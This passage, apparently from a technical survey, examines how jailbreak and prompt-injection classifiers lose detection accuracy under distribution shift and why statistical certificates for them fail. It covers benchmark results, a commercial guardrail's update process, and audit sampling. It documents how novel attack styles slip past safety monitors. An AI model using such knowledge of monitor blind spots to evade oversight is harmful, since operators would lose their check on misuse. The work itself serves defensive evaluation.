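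Even the leave-one-dataset-out test can be too easy, because the omitted dataset may resemble one still used for training. When Fomin left out both collections of direct harmful requests at once, instead of one at a time, the share detected fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin warns that a small gap in this test does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attackers adapt and traffic drifts.

### A certificate for the familiar datasets

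The official test sets make it possible to work out what a certificate would have been worth here. They contain about 49,000 prompts. If each has the same mix as the dataset it belongs to, roughly 13,500 of the prompts are harmless, and this is the rarer class. The probe did not train on them, so the complexity term is zero. At $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side of the AUC theorem is

$$\frac{\ln(13{,}501/0.05)}{13{,}500} = 0.00093$$

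The probe's sample AUC is 0.997, and the bound certifies an AUC of at least 0.994. This certificate is valid and very tight if the prompts are drawn independently from a fixed mixture of the six datasets. It then guarantees that the probe catches at least 80% of attacks from that mixture at a false-alarm rate of 3%, even with the least favorable ROC curve.

On left-out datasets, with the threshold set for a 3.0% false-alarm rate, Fomin's probe caught 63.9% of harmful requests, 55.6% of jailbreaks, 60.4% of injections hidden in documents and emails, and 54.1% of extraction attempts. The only category above 80% was attacks on tool-using agents, at 87.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe caught less than half of the examples in every category. The certificate would still have been true, because it did not cover those datasets, but an operator who applied it to them would have greatly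 overestimated how much the probe would catch.

New sources of harmless text can also push the false-alarm rate above the level a threshold was set to give. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds that flagged 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead controlled false alarms better, but detection rates for some families of jailbreaks were then low despite a high AUC. Several of the detectors compare each prompt with a set of reference examples, and changing those examples to improve detection of one family could worsen detection of others.

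### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Fomin's datasets differ in format and purpose, so moving between them is an abrupt change. Piet and colleagues studied a more gradual change. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and tracked its performance over the remaining months.

The researchers had no access to a company's traffic, so they simulated most of the attacks. A website that collected jailbreaks let users vote on them, and archived copies show how the votes changed. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from the 76 on the site that suited the study. Half of the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most total votes, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites, and the harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations.

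If the developers had held out 300 independent jailbreaks from the first month and the detector had missed none, the binomial bound would have certified a miss rate of at most 1%. By the end of the year, the actual rate had risen to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector each week on its own predictions recovered almost all of the loss. In the last month, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the original detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining on true labels did no better. But retraining on predictions requires a good initial detector. With only one week of labelled data, the retrained detector couldn't reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than a detector that was never retrained (97.5% against 98.0%).

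These losses are much smaller than Fomin's, partly because old jailbreaks with many votes keep appearing in the simulated traffic. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks written by people, apart from a test of two automated attack methods that don't appear in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful response from the language model, the detector retrained weekly caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other.

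A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. It looks for harmful responses and then checks whether the suspected jailbreak also works with other harmful requests. The monitor did worse than the retrained detector on the main dataset, but it doesn't depend on recognising how an attack is worded.

### New threats at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives figures from a guardrail in commercial use. Employees of Sangfor, which sells the guardrail, wrote the paper with academic colleagues.

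Sangfor updates its guardrail when it discovers a new jailbreak technique or a category of harm that the guardrail never learned, such as requests for help with gambling. Its security team may find new techniques through customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers or online forums. Customers report most of the new categories, and software also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. After a person confirms the threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the company retrains the guardrail.

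Sangfor had to add 15 threats in the spring of 2026, about one every four days. The automated process dealt with 14 of them. It failed twice on attacks in a language that the example-writing models were weak in, and people took over. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process.

The paper follows six of the threats in detail. The table gives the guardrail's F1 score on each one, in the order in which Sangfor added them:

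| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

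Each update worked well against the threat it addressed but helped only a little with later threats. After five updates, the score on the third jailbreak technique was still below 70. The starting scores were low partly because the researchers chose threats that had got past the guardrail and that existing guardrails struggle with, so these scores don't show how the guardrail would do on an average new attack.

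The F1 scores also combine two kinds of failure, missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The original guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97.4% of harmful prompts that used the second jailbreak technique, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless prompts written in the same style. After the updates, it caught more than 97% of harmful prompts in both cases, with false-alarm rates of 1.5% and 1.7%. Sangfor's test sets could support a certificate for each threat, but only after the threat had reached Sangfor's customers.

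### Test sets that detectors handle well

Some detectors do well on attacks they haven't trained on. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of malicious image-and-text prompts without labelled harmful examples. It learns from harmless pairs and altered versions of them, such as ones with mismatched text or an inserted harmful phrase. Its AUC was between 0.963 and 0.986 on five sets of attacks from two further benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, where the image and text are safe separately but harmful together, its AUC was 0.854.

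These attacks may not have been entirely new to the detector. One of the five sets uses an attack that also appears in the main evaluation, and the researchers designed the alterations to imitate features of known multimodal jailbreaks. The harmless test items came from MM-Vet, which also supplied the training data, so a detector could score well partly by recognising MM-Vet.

Jing and colleagues ran two more tests that make this explanation less likely. When they trained on MM-Vet and took the harmless test items from another collection, the AUC hardly changed (0.972 against 0.977). In the other test, they put both harmful and harmless requests in images as text, with the same variations in font and colour. The AUC was 0.998, so unusual formatting alone can't explain the detector's success.

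False alarms are a bigger concern. The detector flagged 20.2% of unusual but harmless inputs, such as long or complicated questions, while catching 99.1% of attacks. Each of the five new attack sets was paired with only 200 harmless items, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would be two items, far too few to estimate the rate accurately. Jing and colleagues leave attackers who adapt fully to the detector for future work.

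General-purpose language models are another candidate, since their broad training might help them recognise unfamiliar forms of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark for systems that monitor chatbots. When simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, general models beat five specialised products. One of those products, LLM Guard, did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts in two simpler styles. The BELLS researchers wrote in a post that they ran these tests in January and February 2025, so the models tested are now old.

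*BELLS-O*, a successor benchmark (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised systems now match the best general models on ordinary harmful content, and both detect 93% to 96% of it. General models still have a higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets, and a lower median false-alarm rate. Two specialised detectors perform best on prompt injection.

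The texts in BELLS-O are mostly new, but its 6,406 jailbreak prompts use 13 known techniques, and nobody outside the developers knows how many similar prompts the general models saw in training. The researchers left out borderline content, which makes the test easier than real traffic. But they guarded against the kind of shortcut that Fomin found. They paraphrased every machine-written item in the content tests to hide which model had produced it, and in the test of responses they used harmful and harmless items from the same model.

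A test can also stop being new once a developer prepares for it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports 100% detection on a family of disguised prompts that it describes as out-of-distribution, but the classifier caught 7% without a preprocessing step that undoes the disguise.

Current guard models can do very badly on tasks far from their training data. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests them on harmful tasks for computer-using agents, each split into steps that look innocent on their own. Given all the steps together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the tasks. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%, which suggests that the problem is their training data rather than model size.

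### Classifiers that read the response

A classifier that reads the response may be less exposed to new attack styles. A new jailbreak changes the prompt, but instructions for making a weapon may look much the same however the user obtained them. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives some support for this. It tests a detector on responses from a small language model, without training the detector for the task. The AUC was between 0.963 and 0.993 on three jailbreak benchmarks, and also showing the detector the attack prompt changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

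But part of this task is telling refusals from answers, and response length alone gave a median AUC of 0.908. Separating a dangerous answer from a long, harmless one is harder, and an operator's false-alarm rate depends on it.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 42,899 labelled responses from four frontier models. The responses came from two benchmarks outside the classifiers' training distribution. Two of the classifiers had AUCs of 0.939 and 0.929. For the higher AUC, the equal-spread normal model predicts a detection rate of about 44% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

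A high AUC on prompts is weak evidence that a classifier will catch harmful responses. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports its developers' tests of a guardrail that checks both prompts and responses. On unaltered requests, the AUC was 0.997, and the guardrail missed 4.1% of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. On responses, it missed 18.0% of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, although that test included only 61 harmful responses. On responses from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were both 19.3%.

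*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) finds that scores for detecting harmful intent in prompts can rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. A classifier could therefore have an excellent AUC for harmful intent and still miss the prompts that lead to harmful output.

Nobody appears to have published a leave-one-dataset-out study of classifiers that read responses. Such a study would need several independent collections of harmful responses. Waibl and colleagues note that existing collections are sparse and contain few genuinely harmful responses, because researchers have good reason not to circulate dangerous instructions.

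## Bounds that allow the traffic to change

If April's harmful traffic differs only slightly from March's, a certificate computed in March still bounds how many attacks the classifier will miss in April, once a penalty for the difference is added. Several kinds of bound work this way, but they differ in how they measure the change and what the operator must know about it.

### Total variation distance

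Let $D$ be the old distribution of harmful items and $D'$ the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D') = \sup_A |D(A)-D'(A)|$$

Scoring above the threshold is one such event, so the detection rate can fall by at most this distance:

$$\Pr_{D'}\big(s(X)>t\big) \ge \Pr_{D}\big(s(X)>t\big) - \mathrm{TV}(D,D')$$

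If the certified detection rate is 95% and the distance for harmful traffic is 0.03, the new detection rate is at least 92%. The same distance for harmless traffic quadruples a false-alarm limit of 1% to 4%. AUC can fall by at most the sum of the distances for the two classes.

In the earlier example, a new attack style makes up a share $w$ of harmful traffic, so the event "uses the new style" has probability 0 under $D$ and $w$ under $D'$. No other event has a larger gap between its two probabilities, so the distance is $w$. A certified detection rate of 95% falls to 85% when $w$ is 10%, and to 45% when $w$ is 50%.

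The distance is also hard to measure. A developer could train a model to tell March's texts from April's, and its success would show that the distance is at least a certain size. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on the distance, and the model's failure wouldn't establish one, because the texts may be similar or the model may just be bad at the task.

### PAC-Bayes domain adaptation

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, consider a developer who has labelled data from the old source but only unlabelled data from the new one. They use the fact that one can measure disagreement between classifiers without labels. Draw two classifiers from the posterior and give them the same item. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. The average error rate $R$ is therefore

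$$R = \tfrac12 d + e$$

where $d$ is the chance that the two disagree and $e$ is the chance that both are wrong. Comparing the old and new sources gives their first bound:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + \tfrac12\,|d_{\text{new}}-d_{\text{old}}| + |e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}|$$

The developer can estimate every term except the last, which requires labels from the new source. Germain and colleagues assume it is small and neglect it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) confirms that nobody can estimate or control it without those labels.

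A new attack style can make that term very large. Suppose two classifiers drawn from the posterior disagree on 6% of old harmful items and both miss 2%, so the average miss rate is 5%. A new style then makes up 30% of harmful traffic and gets past every classifier. Disagreement falls to 4.2%, because all the classifiers label the new attacks harmless. The terms the developer can estimate add up to 5.9%, but the true miss rate is 33.5%. The example also favours the bound by assuming that the developer can measure disagreement on harmful items alone, even though unlabelled traffic is nearly all harmless.

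This bound is no help for a single fixed classifier. The classifier never disagrees with itself, so $d$ is zero and $e$ equals $R$. The bound then reduces to $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + |R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}|$, which is true for any two numbers.

Germain and colleagues' second bound treats the part of the new traffic that the old source could never have produced separately. In its simplest form, it is

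$$R_{\text{new}} \le \tfrac12 d_{\text{new}} + \beta\, e_{\text{old}} + \eta$$

$\beta$ is the largest ratio of new frequency to old frequency among items the old source could produce, and $\eta$ is at most the share of new traffic outside the old source. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.7 and $\eta$ is 0.3, so the bound is 2.1% + 1.4% + 30%, or 33.5%, which is exactly right. But the developer must know $\beta$ and $\eta$. Germain and colleagues suggest estimating them from unlabelled data when the correct label for each text stays the same, and they assume that $\eta$ is small. For a new attack style, $\eta$ can be as large as $w$, so the bound has the same weakness as the total variation bound.

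Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that existing bounds become loose and impossible to estimate when the two sources produce different kinds of items. Their alternative uses optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They provide ways to estimate it from data, but these require a sample of the new traffic, so they can't cover an attack style before it appears.

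### Importance weighting

When familiar attack styles only change in frequency, a developer can correct for this by weighting the old data. Each old item gets a weight $r$, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For any quantity $f$, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[r(X)\,f(X)]$$

Suppose role-play jailbreaks grow from 10% to 40% of harmful traffic, and the classifier misses 20% of them and 2% of other harmful items. The miss rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. Weighting each role-play jailbreak in the old data by 4 and every other harmful item by 2/3 gives the new rate without new labels.

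Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight, which is 2 here, so 1,000 old items give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. If role-play jailbreaks had made up 0.1% of the old harmful traffic instead of 10%, their weight would be 400, and 1,000 items would give about as much precision as six. If there had been none, the old data would contain no examples to weight, and the method would fail.

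Enabe and Provasi (2026) combine importance weighting with a PAC-Bayes certificate in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*. They train a neural network to estimate the weights and split the remaining error into two parts. One comes from the finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from errors in the weights, and more labelled data from the old source doesn't remove it. In their tests on tabular data, the certificate fell short of its stated coverage in one case. Coverage was worse where the labels had shifted more, a change that violates the method's assumptions.

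Enabe and Provasi also assume that the old source could have produced everything in the new traffic, which would make the true weights average 1. They therefore force the network's weights to average 1. But if 30% of the new traffic is of a kind the old source could never produce, the true weights on old items average 0.7. Forcing the network's weights to average 1 would then hide that 30% by counting it as more of the old traffic.

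The same limit applies to conformal methods. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a detector of multi-turn jailbreaks whose conformal guarantee held in the paper's tests. The paper lists new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation and leaves methods for handling shift to future work. One method it cites reweights the calibration data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) states that this method requires that the weights be known or very accurately estimated, and that the correct labels depend on the input in the same way as before.

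### Distributionally robust bounds

A distributionally robust bound covers every distribution within a stated distance of the old traffic distribution. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes the standard approach, which takes the highest average loss over all distributions whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old one is at most $\rho$.

For misses and false alarms, the worst case has a simple form. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, explain that it depends only on the old error rate $p$ and the radius. They measure distance with a family of divergences that includes the chi-square divergence, which is half the average of $(r-1)^2$ over the old data, with $r$ the weight defined above. The worst error rate within radius $\rho$ is then

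$$p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)} \quad\text{if } p < \frac{1}{1+2\rho}, \qquad\text{and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

Applied to harmful items alone, the formula gives these limits on the new miss rate:

| Radius $\rho$ | Old miss rate 1% | Old miss rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 48.6% |

The growth of role-play jailbreaks from 10% to 40% is a shift of exactly 0.5. With the old miss rate of 3.8%, the formula gives an upper bound of 22.9% on the new miss rate, which is actually 9.2%. The bound is higher because it also covers attackers who repeat only the prompts that got through. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% after a shift of this size, the developer must certify an old miss rate of at most 0.85%. With the binomial bound, this requires testing 353 harmful items with no misses, compared with 29 when the traffic stays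 the same.

A wholly new style lies outside the set of distributions, however large the radius. Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that an event with zero probability under the old distribution also has zero probability under every distribution in the set. If the style was already present but very rare, a large enough radius can cover its growth, but the bound may then be vacuous. For example, if a style grew from one in a million harmful items to 30%, the chi-square divergence would be about 45,000. At that radius, the bound is vacuous unless the old miss rate was below about one in 90,000.

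A bound based on Wasserstein distance can cover traffic that contains new kinds of items. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the old one. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the loss can change as an item changes. When items can vary continuously, the loss of a classifier with a threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses the threshold. A developer could use a smoother loss, but would still need a measure of distance between texts that puts next year's jailbreaks close to this year's attacks.

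The developer also has to choose the radius. A company with two years of labelled logs could measure how much its traffic changed from month to month, which may be a reasonable guide to ordinary changes in what customers ask about. It is a poor guide to attacks that nobody has invented yet, because their inventors are looking for something the classifier hasn't seen, and nothing limits how far they can go.

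A developer can instead calculate how much the traffic can change before the guarantee no longer holds. This limit is useful for comparing two classifiers, but someone still has to judge whether next month's traffic will stay within it.

### AUC under shift

Nobody appears to have published a PAC-Bayes bound on AUC that allows for distribution shift. Among the closest recent results, Enabe and Provasi's certificate covers only losses on single items, while Zhou and colleagues cover AUC training but address the dependence between pairs, not changes in traffic. Ralaivola and colleagues include an extension to data that are neither independent nor identically distributed, but such a bound concerns the distributions that produced the sample. A developer would still have to relate those distributions to future traffic.

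Researchers have treated AUC under distribution shift mainly as a training problem. *DRAUC* (2023) trains scorers to keep a high AUC on distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the original data. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) corrects for biased collection of positive examples by giving more weight to those less likely to be labeled. These methods might produce better classifiers, but a developer would still need to certify the result.

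One could probably derive a weighted version of the AUC theorem in which each pair's weight is the product of its two items' weights. A harmful item and a harmless item with weights of 4 would form a pair with a weight of 16, so a few pairs could dominate the estimate. The result would still be a bound on AUC, so converting it to a detection rate would raise the same difficulties.

### Guarantees on an average over time

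Online methods drop the i.i.d. assumption and bound an average over the whole sequence. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) is an early PAC-Bayes example. It studies martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. To apply this to a classifier, one can subtract from each loss its expected value given the earlier traffic, and add up the differences. The running total is a martingale even if the source changes with every item. The resulting bound limits how far the measured average loss can be from the average expected loss over the same items, but it does not limit the loss on future traffic.

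Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès, keeps adjusting the classifier to hit a target error rate. A version that moves the threshold directly is easiest to follow. After each harmful item, the operator changes the threshold $t$ by

$$t_{i+1} = t_i - \eta\,(m_i-\alpha)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ now stands for the step size. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers the threshold nine times as much as a detection raises it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then after $T$ harmful items

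$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T m_i-\alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

This holds for any sequence of items, including one chosen by an attacker. The adjustments add up to the difference between the first and last thresholds. That difference can't exceed $1+\eta$, because a threshold below 0 flags everything, so there are no misses to lower it further, and a threshold above 1 flags nothing, so it can't rise further.

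But the average miss rate can meet the target even if the classifier misses most of the harmful items in one week. Suppose 100 harmful items arrive each week for a year, the target miss rate is 10% and $\eta$ is 0.005. One week, with the threshold at 0.50, a new style makes up 70% of harmful items and scores about 0.25. The classifier misses nearly all items in the new style until the threshold has fallen far enough to catch them, which takes about 80 harmful items. It misses 61 of the 100 items that week. If it misses an average of nine a week in the other 51 weeks, the total for the year is 520 out of 5,200, or exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds. At nine misses a week, the threshold would take about a year to return to 0.50, with extra false alarms in the meantime.

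Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of stock-market volatility. It stayed close to its target during the 2008 financial crisis, when a method that didn't adapt failed badly on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they measured performance over windows of 500 trading days, so five bad days in a row would change the average by at most one percentage point.

A larger step size reacts faster but makes the threshold less stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) works out how much of this instability is unavoidable. If the permitted gap between the long-run average and the target shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$, one algorithm can stay within it on every sequence and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. Any tighter requirement makes the error rate at individual moments less accurate on i.i.d. data.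 With a fixed step size, the update above shrinks the gap like $1/T$, so its error rate keeps fluctuating even when traffic doesn't change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, and the operator doesn't need to know the size of the shift. No such method can respond to a new attack before somebody labels an example of it.

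Adapting the threshold also can't fix a scorer that doesn't recognise the new items. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive conformal methods on language-model outputs. When the data drifted over time, the fixed method broke its risk limit in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in 1. When calibration and deployment used different datasets, both methods broke the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The other runs stayed within it by declining to answer almost everything. The equivalent for a harmful-output classifier would be to block nearly all traffic.

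These methods also need labels that operators don't have. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods for adversarial data typically assume the true label becomes known at every step. An operator who reviews only flagged exchanges finds false alarms but never misses. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs labels on only a share of the $T$ rounds, which shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, but its coverage can fall short of the target by the same order. For a million exchanges, the operator would label about 10,000, and coverage could fall short by about one percentage point, ignoring constants. Such a guarantee also applies to the overall error rate, which is a poor measure of detection when harm is rare.

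### Random audits

The most reliable way to measure a classifier's performance on changed traffic is to label some of that traffic. The sample has to be random and include exchanges that the classifier didn't flag. User complaints and news reports can reveal a new attack, but they can't show what share of attacks the classifier caught.

A random audit of a month's logged traffic doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption. The log is fixed, and the randomness comes from how the operator chooses which exchanges to label. A random sample still represents the month correctly if 500 of its 1,000 attacks came from one campaign. If the labels are right, the binomial bound then applies to the share of the month's harmful exchanges that the classifier missed.

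The difficulty is the number of labels. Certifying 90% detection takes 29 harmful items if the classifier misses none of them, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many takes about 29,000 labels on average. At one minute per exchange, that is more than 480 hours of work. A company that audits every month and wants to be 95% confident that all 12 of a year's certificates are true needs 53 harmful items a month, or about 53,000 labels. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) gives a bound that holds at every sample size at once, so a developer can check it after each new label. This helps in deciding when to stop labelling one source, but it doesn't make the certificate valid for a different source.

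Operators need fewer labels if they sample more heavily at high scores. Suppose a month has a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Reviewers check all the flagged exchanges and find 950 of the harmful ones, so the classifier missed 50 among the roughly 990,000 others. Suppose 40 of these misses are among the 20,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. A uniform sample of 20,000 unflagged exchanges would contain only about one miss. If the operator instead labels 10,000 exchanges from just below the threshold and 10,000 from the rest, the sample will contain about 20 misses.

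To correct for the uneven sampling, the operator weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. A miss from just below the threshold counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as 97. The estimated number of misses is then right on average, and its standard deviation falls from about 50 to about 32. If all 50 misses had been just below the threshold, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 7.

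The saving therefore depends on the classifier giving fairly high scores to the attacks it misses. A new style of attack may score close to zero, as an ordinary question about cooking would. In the example, the operator will then usually find no harmful items among the 10,000 low-scoring exchanges. At 95% confidence, that result still allows for about 290 misses among the 970,000 exchanges the sample represents. Adding the 40 misses near the threshold would put the detection rate at only 74%. To certify 90%, the operator would have to label about 44,000 low-scoring exchanges and find none harmful. Assuming that low-scoring traffic is safe would avoid this work, but a successful new attack would make that assumption false.

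A second model could help choose which low-scoring exchanges to label, since it may detect attacks that the first one misses. The estimate stays valid as long as every exchange has a known, positive chance of being chosen.

Even a perfect audit certifies only the period it sampled. If reviewers finish labelling March's traffic in mid-April, the operator learns how well the classifier did in March. The sample doesn't include an attack style that appeared on 2 April, and Sangfor had to add a new threat to its guardrail every few days. More frequent audits would shorten the delay, but the number of harmful items each audit requires doesn't depend on the length of the period, so four weekly audits would take about four times as many labels as one monthly audit. They would still miss an attack that began the day after the last sample.
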